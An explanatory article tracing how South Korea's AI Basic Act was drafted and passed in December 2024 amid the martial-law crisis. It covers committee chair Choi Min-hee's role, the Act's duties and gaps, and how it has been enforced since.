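# Choi Min-hee and the passage of South Korea's AI Basic Act in December 2024

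## How Choi Min-hee's committee turned 19 AI bills into one

The AI Basic Act, in full the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of a Foundation of Trust, is South Korea's general law on artificial intelligence. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, and it has been in force since 22 January 2026. The Assembly's Science, ICT, Broadcasting and Communications Committee (the Science and ICT Committee) produced the text. Its chair was Choi Min-hee of the Democratic Party, then the main opposition. Choi, born in 1960, was a journalist, a media-reform campaigner and vice-chair of the state Broadcasting Commission before she entered the Assembly in 2012 on her party's proportional list. She lost a constituency race in Namyangju, a city just outside Seoul, in 2016, and a mayoral race there in 2022. In April 2024 she won the seat of Namyangju A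 with 51 percent of the vote, and that June the Assembly elected her to chair the committee.

### The path of a bill

The Assembly has a single chamber of 300 members. Any ten of them can introduce a bill, which goes first to the standing committee for its subject. A subcommittee works through the wording and sends its version to the full committee for a vote. When several bills cover the same subject, the committee can replace them with a single text, called a committee alternative. The Legislation and Judiciary Committee checks that text for legal form and for conflicts with other laws, and the whole Assembly takes the final vote in a plenary session. The bill then goes to the government. The president has 15 days to promulgate it or veto it by sending it back, and the Assembly can override a veto only if two-thirds of the members voting agree.

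A committee chair can do much to speed up or delay a bill. She calls and runs the meetings, and she sets the agenda after consulting the lead member from each party. But she has one vote, like every other member, and cannot rewrite a bill on her own. She also has no say over when the Legislation and Judiciary Committee takes up a bill, and the Speaker decides what reaches the plenary session.

In the April 2024 election, the Democratic Party and its allied list won 175 seats, against 108 for President Yoon Suk Yeol's People Power Party. The opposition could therefore have passed an AI law without any ruling-party votes, but Yoon could have vetoed it. Even with the smaller opposition parties, the Democrats fell short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. By November 2024 Yoon had vetoed more than twenty bills, including four broadcasting bills that Choi's committee had sent up that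 summer, and he might well have vetoed an AI law that only the opposition supported.

### From July 2020 to May 2024

Sources disagree about when the legislative process began, mostly because they count from different bills. The OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an entry in its database of AI policies, gives July 2020, the month Lee Sang-min, then a Democratic Party lawmaker, introduced a bill on AI research, industry promotion and ethical responsibility. The Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI', says "Regulation must be practical"* dates the discussion to 2021, which fits a bill that Jeong Pil-mo, also a Democrat, introduced in July of that year. Its title already paired fostering AI with a "foundation of trust". The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill* dates the proposal to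 December 2022, when Yoon Doo-hyun of the People Power Party introduced a bill. None of the three names a bill, so these matches rest on the dates alone.

Lawmakers first tried to merge AI bills in the 21st Assembly. In February 2023 a subcommittee of the same committee passed a text that combined seven AI bills and had the backing of the Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry), according to Legal 500's *TMT*, a guide to technology law. The text then stalled. In South Korea, unfinished bills lapse when the Assembly's term ends. Legal 500's *Latest Legislative Trends in Korea Regarding AI* reports that nine AI bills lapsed this way on 29 May 2024. Lawmakers immediately started again and had introduced 11 new ones by 28 October.

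### The hearing of 24 September 2024

The committee held its first hearing on the new bills on 24 September, when ten were pending. Nearly everyone there wanted a law. According to The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly*, the People Power Party put promoting the industry first, while the Democratic Party cared more about safety rules, ethical principles and oversight systems. Companies had reason to want a law, since several ministries were each pursuing their own AI policy and firms had no common standard.

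Bae Kyung-hoon, who headed LG's AI research institute, asked for a minimal set of standards that lawmakers could amend later. The Asia Business Daily's *Special Measures Needed Such as Personal Data Regulation Sandbox* reported his argument that firms cannot neglect safety because their survival already depends on customers' trust, and that rules should target misuse of AI rather than the technology itself. Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, also wanted a short law of general principles, with detailed rules left to each sector, but he asked for three exemptions. He wanted developers to be able to train models on original personal data in a secure setting, and to use copyrighted works without consent if they paid modest compensation afterwards. He also wanted them to be able to license public data that agencies were withholding on privacy grounds, provided they accepted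 liability if personal details leaked.

Yoo Seung-ik, who spoke as a researcher at Handong University and is a deputy director at the civic group People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, thought the bills contained very little regulation to argue about. He wanted the law to specify who must comply, what they must do, and where a person harmed by an AI system can complain. He also wanted an independent supervisor, which the National Human Rights Commission had recommended. Choi Min-hee urged members to combine the bills into one.

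The bills differed less than the speeches did. Yoo's group, the lawyers' association Minbyun, the Institute for Digital Rights and the network Jinbonet reviewed all 11 in *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024), a civil-society opinion of 31 October. Eight of the 11, three from the ruling party and five from the Democrats, had similar lists of high-risk fields and similar duties for the companies working in them. Party was not a very good guide to a bill's contents either. The bill by Kim Woo-young, a Democrat, included a clause to allow new AI products first and regulate them afterwards. Lawmakers had removed that clause in the previous Assembly after civic groups objected. The bill by Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party included principles of non-discrimination and transparency that most of the Democratic bills lacked.

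### The November deal

The remaining disputes were over who would enforce the law and how far it would reach, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The culture ministry had also raised concerns about requiring companies to store or disclose their training data, and the final text has no such requirement.

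The decisive step came from outside the committee on 13 November, when the two parties' policy chiefs, Kim Sang-hoon of the People Power Party and Jin Sung-joon of the Democrats, agreed on the AI Basic Act. On 21 November, the subcommittee passed a text merging 19 bills. It also passed the repeal of an unpopular law on mobile phone subsidies, though with less agreement. The Asia Business Daily quoted a ruling-party member, Park Chung-kwon, complaining that the replacement rules were stricter than the ones they replaced, but reported no such dispute over the AI text.

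The full committee, chaired by Choi, approved the bill on 26 November. The vote was unanimous, according to the law firm Yulchon's note *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). DataGuidance's *South Korea* describes the same day's business as a decision not to refer the 19 bills to the plenary session. This is normal procedure, because the committee alternative goes forward in place of the bills it absorbs. A final vote was expected as early as 28 November, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Science and ICT Committee Approves AI Basic Act*, but it came a month later.

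*AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a client note by the law firm Shin & Kim on the Act's passage, lists the sponsors of all 19 bills. Comparing that list with the 11 bills in the civic groups' opinion shows how many were introduced at the last moment.

| Sponsors | Bills | Pending at the end of October 2024 | Added by 21 November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling party | 5 | Ahn Cheol-soo, Jeong Jeom-sig, Kim Sung-won, Bae Jun-young | Jeong Hee-yong |
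| Opposition | 12 | Cho In-cheol, Min Hyung-bae, Kwon Chil-seung, Han Min-soo, Hwang Hee, Lee Hoon-ki, Kim Woo-young | Lee Jeong-heon, Hwang Jung-a, Lee Hae-min, Chung Dong-young, Choi Min-hee |
| Joint | 2 | none | Cho Seung-rae and Lee In-seon (both bills) |

Choi's own bill was one of the later ones, introduced with ten co-sponsors in the week of 11 to 17 November, the same week as the policy chiefs' deal. Its title was 인공지능 산업 육성 및 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 법률안, or Bill on Fostering the AI Industry and Creating a Foundation of Trust. Shin & Kim (2024), in a weekly bulletin of new legislation, described her bill and two others, by Lee Hae-min and Chung Dong-young, as meant to make the country more competitive by promoting AI innovation and the growth of the industry. That was the ruling party's theme at the hearing more than her own party's, although the title of her bill gives trust equal weight.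 The bulletin is weak evidence of what was in any of the three bills, since it covers them all in a single line.

A bill so new seems unlikely to have been the basis of the merged text. Other members were still filing bills too. Jeong Hee-yong introduced one on 18 November, complaining that each ministry was handling AI separately. On the same day Cho Seung-rae, a Democrat, and Lee In-seon of the People Power Party introduced a joint bill to regulate AI that could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. The 19 included both of these bills but not one by Sung Il-jong, which Shin & Kim's bulletin for that week (2024) lists under 20 November, one day before the subcommittee's vote.

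### What each side got

Most of the Act is devoted to supporting the AI industry. Articles 13 to 25 deal with research, standards, training data, small firms, start-ups, skilled staff, AI clusters and data centres, according to the official English contents list from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2025). The science minister must draw up a national AI plan every three years. The Act also gave a legal basis to an AI Safety Institute and to the National AI Committee, which the president chairs and which had been working without one since September 2024. In *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, an article on the Act and social security, Yang (2025) judges the Act a mixture of the European approach, which starts from basic rights, and the American one, which starts from industry, with rather more weight on industry.

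The duties for companies are in Articles 31 to 36, and they fall mainly on two kinds of system. High-impact AI means systems that may seriously affect or endanger human life, physical safety or basic rights and that belong to one of the fields the Act lists. Generative AI means systems that produce text, sound, images, video and the like by imitating the data fed into them. Under the Act, as Shin & Kim set it out:

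- A company offering a product or service built on high-impact or generative AI must tell users so in advance. It must also label what generative AI produces, and disclose deepfakes as such.
- A company must check for itself whether its system is high-impact, and can ask the science minister for a ruling if it is unsure.
- For high-impact AI it must have a plan for managing risks, a way of explaining the system (including an outline of the training data), measures to protect users, human oversight and written records of all this, plus anything else the National AI Committee decides.
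- For very large models, above a size that the Act leaves to later rules, it must identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's whole life, and report the results to the minister.
- Foreign companies above a certain size must appoint an agent in South Korea.

The Act's measures for high-impact AI are nearly the same as the six in the bill by Jeong Jeom-sig of the ruling People Power Party. Seven of the other October bills had similar measures. The Act's safety duty for very large models also most closely resembles a provision in Jeong's bill, the only one of the 11 October bills with a safety duty for generative AI. So, on paper at least, some of the Act's main safety provisions had ruling-party support before the negotiations began.

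The text changed most on enforcement. Civic groups had complained in October that none of the 11 bills punished a company for neglecting its duties on high-risk AI, and that a duty without a penalty would change nothing. The Act sets fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000 at the time), but only for three violations: failing to tell users in advance that a service runs on AI, failing to appoint a domestic agent, and disobeying an order from the minister to stop or correct a violation. A company that deploys high-impact AI with no human oversight can therefore be fined for this only if the minister investigates and issues an order, and the company ignores it. The committee added the power to investigate when it drafted the alternative, as The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reported.

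The civic groups also won some smaller concessions. They had named education among the fields missing from the bills' high-risk lists, and the Act's list includes the assessment of school pupils, according to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*. They had also asked for a mandatory assessment of how high-risk AI affects human rights. Under the Act, companies only have to make an effort to have one done, and those that do get preference in government purchasing. The groups won no concession on who would supervise the law. The science ministry enforces it, and they regarded the ministry as a promoter of the industry with little interest in rights.

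### Prohibited AI and the word "high-impact"

The European Union's AI Act, the obvious model, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and bans those in the highest, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* (2025) explains. South Korea's law does not list any banned systems. The Asia Business Daily attributed the omission to industry's worry about excessive regulation. Even among the 11 bills pending in October, only Kwon Chil-seung's had an article on prohibited AI, and it left the choice of systems to a later decree.

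The four civic groups wanted the statute itself to ban practices such as social scoring of citizens, databases of faces scraped from the internet, real-time remote biometric identification, and predictive policing. They pointed out that the EU bans these practices, with fines of up to 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, and asked whether South Korea's silence meant that it intended to allow them. They also argued that waiting would make a ban harder to pass, because companies that had already built such systems would resist it. Delay would also hurt the industry, they said, by letting firms invest in products that the state might later outlaw.

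Lee Hae-min, a former Google employee who sits for the small opposition Rebuilding Korea Party, addressed the criticism in a session with reporters on 28 November, two days after the committee's vote. "Regulation must be practical. You cannot regulate imagination," Lee said, according to The Asia Business Daily. Lee described a basic law as a flexible framework to which lawmakers could add specific laws for each field, and said its main purpose should be promotion, just as traffic lights had helped the car industry grow.

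The first half of that reply misses the objection. Social scoring and face-scraping already existed in 2024, and the groups had named a company, Clearview AI, that was scraping faces. The second half is stronger, because a framework law doesn't stop the Assembly from banning predictive policing in a separate statute. But Lee did not address the real point of disagreement, which is whether the Assembly would ever pass such a ban against the resistance the groups predicted.

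Lee had also supplied the Act's central term, "high-impact" AI. Most of the earlier bills used "high-risk," as the EU does. Lee proposed the change because rules written around service providers and their direct users can leave out other people a system affects, and gave the example of a celebrity whose voice was used to train a voice model. Lee admitted that the two terms cover much the same industries and called the difference philosophical.

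The civic groups had made a very similar complaint in October. They pointed out that when an AI system assesses someone's welfare claim, that person is not obviously a "user" of the system, and that only Hwang Hee's bill gave even users a right to an explanation or a right to object. The new term addressed this gap, but the duties only partly reflect it. Companies must give users advance notice and take measures to protect them, but need only try to carry out the assessment that looks at people's basic rights more broadly.

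## How the bill passed during the martial-law crisis

The Science and ICT Committee approved the AI bill on 26 November 2024, and the full National Assembly passed it on 26 December. In between, President Yoon declared martial law and the Assembly suspended him from office. The acting president who replaced him held the post until 27 December, the day after the AI bill passed.

| Date | The crisis | The AI bill |
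|---|---|---|
| 26 November 2024 | | The Science and ICT Committee approves it |
| 28 November | | The first expected date for a plenary vote passes without one |
| 3–4 December | Yoon declares martial law; the Assembly votes it down overnight | |
| 7 December | The first vote to impeach Yoon fails | |
| 14 December | The Assembly impeaches Yoon; Prime Minister Han Duck-soo becomes acting president | |
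| 17 December | | The Legislation and Judiciary Committee approves it |
| 19 December | Han vetoes six opposition bills | |
| 26 December | The Democrats file a motion to impeach Han | The plenary session passes it |
| 27 December | The Assembly impeaches Han; Finance Minister Choi Sang-mok becomes acting president | |
| 10 January 2025 | | It reaches the government |
| 15 January | Investigators arrest Yoon | |
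| 21 January | | The government promulgates it |

### Why the vote slipped from 28 November

The bill missed its first planned vote on 28 November, five days before martial law, so the crisis could not have caused the delay. The most likely reason is the Assembly's own timetable. Under the National Assembly Act, the Legislation and Judiciary Committee must normally wait five days after receiving another committee's bill before taking it up, and can skip the wait only in urgent cases. The Science and ICT Committee voted on 26 November, only two days before the planned vote. Keeping that date required a waiver, which the Legislation and Judiciary Committee evidently did not grant.

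Under the Assembly's provisional schedule, the AI bill would not have reached a final vote in the first week of December even if Yoon had not declared martial law. The schedule, which Shin & Kim published on 2 December, the day before martial law, listed plenary sessions for Monday and Wednesday. But the Legislation and Judiciary Committee planned to spend Tuesday on requests for audits and the rest of its time on its own bills.

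### From martial law to impeachment

Yoon declared martial law late on the evening of 3 December. The military's first decree banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and Yoon sent hundreds of troops and police to stop lawmakers from voting. Enough lawmakers got into the chamber to hold a vote, they rejected martial law unanimously, and the Cabinet lifted it about six hours after it began (ABC News, *South Korea's acting leader vetoes opposition-sponsored bills, deepening political strife*). Yoon defended the declaration as a warning to the Democratic Party, which in his view was using its majority to obstruct him.

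The Assembly then spent most of its time on the people responsible for martial law. On 7 December ruling-party members walked out of the first vote to impeach Yoon, leaving it short of the 200 votes needed. On 12 December lawmakers impeached the justice minister and the national police chief. They also passed laws to appoint two special prosecutors, one for martial law and one for a stock-manipulation case involving Yoon's wife, according to JURIST's *South Korea parliament approves impeachment motions against Justice Minister and Police Chief* (2024). Two days later 204 members voted to impeach Yoon. The opposition had 192 seats, so at least 12 votes came from Yoon's own party.

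Asia Economy's *Minister of Science and Technology Yusangim* described the AI bill on 11 December as stalled by martial law, with its passage that year uncertain. Yoo Sang-im, the science minister, told reporters the same day that the procedures were almost complete and asked for their support. He said the bill needed only the Legislation and Judiciary Committee's approval to be finalised soon. The committee took it up three days after President Yoon's impeachment.

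### The meeting of 17 December

Members of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee agreed that the bill should pass quickly and approved it that morning. But they also had complaints, which The Asia Business Daily reported in some detail.

Kim Yong-min, a Democrat, questioned Article 4(2), which exempts AI for national defence or national security from the Act and leaves a presidential decree to define what qualifies. Kim thought this amounted to "broadly excluding everything", and asked whether the exemption could cover uses like tracking lawmakers' locations, which Kim said someone had done during the "recent insurrection". The concern was plausible, because Hong Jang-won, a deputy director of the National Intelligence Service, had told lawmakers on 6 December that the head of military counterintelligence asked for help in locating politicians on the night of martial law. (Yoon's lawyer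 denied that Yoon had ordered the arrest of any opponent.) Since the president issues presidential decrees, the bill would also let a future president decide how much military AI to exempt, and a sitting president had sent soldiers into the Assembly two weeks earlier.

Yoo answered that the bill should go ahead as a basic law, and that the Assembly could pass new legislation on defence "if necessary". Kim then proposed counting defence AI as high-impact AI, which would have made it subject to the duties for such systems. Yoo similarly replied that matters needing their own law should get one later.

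Kim had found a gap, but closing it would have achieved less than the question implied. Exempting a system from the AI Basic Act does not make it legal to track a politician with it, because other laws govern location data and phone records. The Act would not have forbidden such tracking even without the exemption, since it bans no use of AI. The exemption also covers only AI developed and used solely for defence or security. A commercial system that the army borrowed for one night should arguably remain subject to the Act, although much depends on how the decree defines the exempt systems.

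The second complaint came from Park Jun-tae of the ruling People Power Party, who objected to Article 40. The article lets the science ministry investigate a company when it finds or suspects a violation, or when someone reports one. Officials can enter the company's offices and examine its books. Park said that this power was new and that lawmakers should not add content that was missing from the original bills. The article was indeed a late addition. The ministry brought it to the subcommittee on 21 November, the day of the vote, according to Asia Economy's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause Processed*. The ministry explained that it needed the power for cases such as deepfake crimes, and members approved the article without much discussion. Park was therefore criticising a power that his own party's government had requested. Without it, however, the ministry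 would have found it hard to enforce most of the duties on high-impact AI.

Jeong Hyang-mi, head of the culture ministry's copyright bureau, also made a late request that the article on transparency require companies to disclose a list of the data they had used to train generative AI. Kim Hyun, the Democrats' lead member on the Science and ICT Committee, called this unacceptable. Kim Hyun argued that the Act did not need a special provision on copyright because it already gives way to other laws that have such provisions. Yoo also objected, saying that Han Duck-soo, who had been acting president for three days, had settled the matter that same morning and that the bureau chief seemed to have ignored the chain of command. Han's early involvement suggests that the government wanted nothing to delay the bill.

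### The defence exemption since 2024

In September 2026 the defence ministry was still pursuing a separate Defence AI Act, 오 (2026) reported in *국방부, '소버린 AI'·국방AI법으로 신뢰 기반 구축 나선다*. The law was part of a larger plan to treat AI as a core military capability and to build up the country's own models, data and infrastructure for it. A week later the National AI Strategy Committee, the renamed National AI Committee, promised to support the law's early enactment, according to 박 (2026) in *국가AI전략위, AI 보안 전면화·국방 특화 AI 등 성과 낸다*.

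The same committee adopted a framework for all AI legislation on 6 November 2026. In the 29 months since the Assembly opened, lawmakers had introduced 477 bills that mentioned AI, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's full four-year term. The framework therefore directs ministries to amend the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before they draft new ones. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) explains that defence and national security are the main exception. The Act does not cover them, so the government will consider a separate law first.

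Yoo's answer to Kim became government policy, but almost two years later it had not led to a law. Any law that does follow may not be the one Kim had in mind, because a statute meant to equip the armed forces with AI could easily omit limits on using it against people at home, which Kim had asked about.

### The plenary session of 26 December

After the committee approved the bill, Asia Economy's *Only the National Assembly Plenary Session Remains for the 'AI Basic Act'* gave 30 December as the date of the final vote, but the vote took place on 26 December. Asia Economy's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act* reported that 260 of the 264 members present voted for the bill, one voted against and three abstained. Even if every opposition member voted in favour, at least 68 of the ruling party's 108 members must have done the same.

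The parties agreed on little else that day. In the same session the Assembly approved three justices for the Constitutional Court, which was about to decide whether to remove Yoon. Most ruling-party members refused to take part in the vote. Han had just announced that he would not appoint the three until the parties agreed. The Democrats responded with a motion to impeach him, which passed the next day with 192 votes.

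Several other bills passed on 26 December. Lawmakers repealed the ten-year-old law on mobile phone subsidies, as the subcommittee had proposed in November. They also passed three education bills and a bill on AI textbooks, which the government had been about to introduce in schools. That bill reclassified the textbooks as "educational materials", so each principal could decide whether to adopt them. Another bill, from Choi Min-hee's committee, would bring back collecting the public broadcasting fee with the electricity bill. The Assembly passed a plan to double the limit on insured bank deposits, to 100 million won, later in December.

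### Vetoes and promulgation

Both acting presidents readily used the veto. On 19 December, Han vetoed six bills, including four on aid to farming and fisheries and one giving lawmakers more power to demand witnesses and documents. Choi Sang-mok, who replaced Han, vetoed a Democratic bill on school funding on 14 January and announced three principles for future vetoes, Asia Economy reported.

The AI Basic Act had reached the government four days earlier. According to IAPP, Choi Sang-mok had 15 days to promulgate or veto it. He promulgated it on 21 January. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* lists it as Law No. 20676.

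Acting President Choi Sang-mok vetoed the AI textbook bill on the same day, according to Asia Economy's *AI Textbook 'Educational Materials' Law Vetoed*. He also vetoed the broadcasting-fee bill that day, though the Assembly overrode him in April. All three bills had passed the Assembly on the same afternoon. Party support can explain why only the AI Basic Act became law that January. Most ruling-party members had voted for it, whereas the party had asked for a veto of the textbook bill, according to Asia Economy's *Acting President Choi Likely to Veto High School Free Education Extension*. Neither subject nor committee can explain the difference, because two of the bills were about AI and two came from Choi Min-hee's committee. A veto of the Act would have been futile anyway, because its 260 votes were well over the two-thirds needed to override one.

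### Why this bill survived

Many bills did not pass that winter. Asia Economy's *Talked about People's Livelihood, but* reported on 31 December that pension reform had stalled, along with laws on the power grid, high-level radioactive waste and support for chipmakers. It said that bills the parties did not dispute had passed despite the conflict, including the AI Basic Act.

The chip bill is the best comparison because it had most of what the AI bill had except an agreement between the parties. The ruling party was leading it, a senior Democrat said that members of the committee handling it agreed it was urgent, and it would have helped one of the country's most important industries. But the parties could not agree on whether to exempt highly paid chip researchers from the 52-hour limit on the working week, and each blamed the other for the delay. Industry demand and government support were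 evidently not enough to pass a bill in December 2024. The AI bill also had the 13 November deal between the parties' policy chiefs, which is the best-supported explanation for its passage.

The deal's timing probably mattered too. The previous Assembly's AI bill had died after a subcommittee approved it, in much calmer conditions. By 3 December 2024, the new bill had also passed the full committee unanimously and had only two stages left. If Yoon had declared martial law a month earlier, before the parties had merged their bills, they probably would not have merged them that winter.

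The science ministry's support explains the bill's signature better than it explains the vote. The science minister lobbied for the bill during the crisis, and the government rejected the culture ministry's request rather than let it reopen the text. By contrast, the education ministry opposed the textbook bill.

Companies also wanted a law, as long as it did not lead to regulation. One industry official told Asia Economy on 17 December that the bill caused little disagreement because it had only basic content, and warned that the industry would react badly if later policies turned into regulation. The Act leaves its size thresholds and the scope of its defence exemption to later rules, and the official's comments suggest that deferring such details helped make the deal possible. In Asia Economy's *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"*, published in March 2025, a senior ministry official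 said that because AI was developing so fast, the ministry had decided to enact the law first and supplement it later through amendments or decrees.

### Whether the crisis shortened scrutiny

Critics soon called the Act hasty, and by the end of February 2025 a group of 65 experts had begun to study amendments. Most of the haste came before martial law. Apart from the September hearing, members had reportedly discussed the AI bills only once, on 3 September, before the subcommittee passed the merged text on 21 November. That meeting lasted five hours and also dealt with the phone-subsidy law and a bill on digital inclusion. The committee had spent the previous three days questioning the nominee for president of KBS, the public broadcaster. Some lawmakers' offices started preparing for the AI bill only after that, and worked overnight. One aide complained that political fights over broadcasting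 took priority over policy. By comparison, the European Union took three years to move from the first proposal of its AI Act to the final text.

Outsiders had little chance to check the text either. On the day of the full committee's vote, Yoo (2024) reported for the news service MLex, in *South Korea's basic law on AI moves closer to final approval*, that the details were still undisclosed. Yoo expected the law to leave out high-performance models such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, but the Act includes a safety duty for very large models.

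Martial law gave the Legislation and Judiciary Committee more time to review the bill. A plenary vote on 28 November would have left it two days at most. It ended up with three weeks, but used only one morning. The crisis may well have distracted lawmakers and reporters who would otherwise have looked harder at the text, but that is difficult to measure. The crisis also prompted a question that probably nobody would have asked in November, when soldiers hunting for lawmakers would have seemed absurd.

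## Choi Min-hee's statements on the Act and what followed

The press recorded very little of what Choi Min-hee said about the AI Basic Act. Her first known statement dates from the committee's hearing on 24 September 2024, where she urged members to combine the AI bills into one. The Korea Times paraphrased her in one sentence at the end of an article translated from its sister paper, the Hankook Ilbo, and did not report her reasons. None of the ten bills pending that day was hers. Merging them was also the ordinary next step for a committee chair, and her call does not show which one she preferred. The same article described safety as a priority of the Democratic Party but did not attribute that view to Choi.

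Her own bill followed in mid-November. Assembly bills open with the sponsor's reasons for proposing them, so hers should give a fuller account of her views at the time than the single line in the law firm's bulletin.

No public statement by Choi has been found from either of the two most important votes, the committee's on 26 November and the plenary session's on 26 December. The Asia Business Daily illustrated its report on the committee's vote with a photograph of her, taken during a dispute over the broadcasting regulator, but did not quote her. She may well have spoken on both days, and the Assembly's minutes, her party's releases or her own social media could contain remarks that the newspapers did not report.

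### How Yoo and Cho described the passage

On 26 December, Yoo Sang-im, the science minister, called the enactment "not the end but the beginning" and promised to move quickly on detailed rules, support for industry and national computing infrastructure for AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed*. In a release the same day from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024), he said the Act would remove uncertainty for companies and encourage large public and private investment. He also called it a milestone towards making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers.

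Cho In-cheol (also spelled Jo In-cheol), a Democrat, spoke mostly about his own city, Gwangju. He hoped the Act would be a "stepping stone" for the city, which had invested 426.5 billion won in an AI cluster since 2020 and was planning a second phase worth 900 billion won. The Asia Business Daily's *Jo Incheol* described his bill, his first in the new Assembly, as having laid the foundation for the merged text. This is hard to verify because many of the 19 bills had similar provisions.

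Neither man mentioned protecting people from AI in his quoted remarks, although the ministry's release listed the Act's safety duties. Cho left this out even though his party had stressed safety at the September hearing, so Choi's views may also differ from her party's position.

### Choi's positions in 2025

Choi's next known position on AI came on 19 February 2025, when all 20 members of the Science and ICT Committee, from four parties, pledged to do their utmost to support the AI industry. MLex's *South Korea parliament committee vows support for AI development in rare statement* (2025) described the pledge as significant because it came during political turmoil, with Yoon suspended and the Constitutional Court yet to rule on his impeachment. Some of the members had just visited Naver, the country's largest internet company. The headline of The Asia Business Daily's *Catch the China Deep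 Seek... Science and ICT Committee to Visit Naver1784* (2025) presented the visit as a response to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had startled the industry a month earlier. The pledge covered Choi as a member of the committee, but MLex's summary did not quote her.

Choi gave reasons of her own on 16 April 2025, twelve days after the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office, when she introduced a bill to reorganise the government's work on AI. The bill would have turned the science ministry into a Ministry of Science, Technology, Information, Communications and Artificial Intelligence. Its minister would have become a deputy prime minister and coordinated AI and science policy across the government. The ministry's broadcasting duties would have gone to the Korea Communications Commission, the broadcasting regulator, and its postal service to a new agency.

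Choi argued that broadcasting policy and AI policy were "fundamentally different in nature", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Chairperson Choi Min-hee of the Science and Technology Committee Proposes Bill*. She wanted the regulator to take full responsibility for broadcasting and the new ministry to concentrate on "promoting AI and science and technology industries".

Civic groups had already objected to having the science ministry supervise the Act, because the ministry also promotes the industry. Choi's bill would have given it a higher rank and an even stronger focus on promotion, and she is not known to have addressed this problem. A deputy prime minister might be better able to make other ministries cooperate on safety, but Choi's quoted argument was about efficiency and industry.

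Part of her plan came about. Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party won the presidential election in June 2025, and by December the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, was also a deputy prime minister, although the ministry had kept its name. Bae had spoken for LG at the 2024 hearing. It is unclear how much Choi's bill contributed to the change.

Choi's last known involvement with the Act was in an amendment that the Assembly passed on 30 December 2025, before the Act took effect. The amendment merged nine bills, and The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Amendment Passes National Assembly* listed Choi first among four sponsors. It gave a legal basis to the reorganised National AI Strategy Committee and to new AI research institutes. It also requires public bodies to give AI products priority consideration when they buy goods or services, and can protect them from liability if such a product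 causes damage.

The amendment also requires the government to consider the views of disabled and elderly people when making AI policy, and lets it help people who cannot afford AI services. A draft decree of May 2026 also included jobseekers, women with interrupted careers, farmers, fishers and employees of small firms outside the capital region in this group, according to Shin & Kim.

Bae praised the amendment as a product of cooperation between the government and the Assembly. But Yoo (2025) reported for MLex, in *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved*, that it left the disputed rules and penalties unchanged. It is unclear which of its provisions came from Choi's bill, and she is not known to have commented on the amendment.

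Promoting the AI industry is the best-documented of Choi's concerns. It appears in the title of her 2024 bill, in the committee's pledge and in her reasons for a new ministry. She also gave considerable attention to institutions, mainly as a way to promote AI more efficiently. Her record on safety contains little beyond the word "trust" in the bill's title. She is not known to have commented on whether the Act should ban any uses of AI, whether its fines are adequate, or whether it should exempt defence. This silence could reflect her priorities, but a committee chair also has good reason to stay out of arguments over wording while the parties are bargaining, and newspapers printed only a small part of what she said.

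### The grace period on fines

The ministry had intended to publish the detailed rules in the first half of 2025. It did not release a first draft of the enforcement decree until 8 September, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), a review for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. That left companies just over four months to prepare.

Companies had been asking for more time since early in the year. Park Seong-ho, the head of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, told the Science and ICT Committee on 25 February 2025 that the Act's support for industry should start first and its regulations two or three years later. The Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* reported that he also worried about the ministry's power to inspect a company's offices on the basis of a complaint alone, which a competitor could invent. One lawmaker later proposed delaying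 the Act until January 2029. In November 2025, the government chose a compromise in which the Act would take effect on time but the ministry would impose no fines for at least a year.

The duties have applied since 22 January 2026, so a company that ignores them is breaking the law, but it can't be fined yet. Civil-society groups complained that suspending fines removed the few consequences the Act had. Those consequences were already slight. Lee considers the maximum fine of 30 million won too small to matter to most medium and large companies, and notes that the European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million. The suspension probably makes little difference to a company like Naver.

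The year without fines matters more to small firms, which have the same duties as large ones but often no legal department. In a December 2025 survey of 101 local AI start-ups by Startup Alliance, 98 percent did not feel ready to comply. This year was a relief for them, although it could encourage others to put off complying. As of July 2026, it was unclear whether the ministry would extend the grace period beyond January 2027. Lee recommends phasing in enforcement with higher penalties instead.

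The Act does little for some victims even when fines apply. In a case from January 2026, Grok, the AI model of Elon Musk's company xAI, could turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit ones. The Act would only have required a label on the resulting image, which does not much help the person in the photograph. Another South Korean law makes it a crime to create sexual deepfakes for distribution, so Lee wants the government to align the Act with such laws.

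### The dispute over high-impact AI

Yoo had promised that the Act would remove uncertainty, but it has not done so for high-impact AI, which carries the most demanding duties. Choi Kyung-jin, the law professor who had spoken at the 2024 hearing, told the committee in February 2025 that the problem was vague concepts such as "high-impact" and "significant impact". The draft decree did not resolve this. It directed the ministry to consider how widely a system is used, how severe and frequent its risks to basic rights are, and the particular features of its use, but a company can reasonably disagree with the ministry about all of these.

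The decree sets a threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations, a measure of the computing used to train a model, above which developers have a separate safety duty. A model above that threshold can also be high-impact, in which case its developer has two sets of duties.

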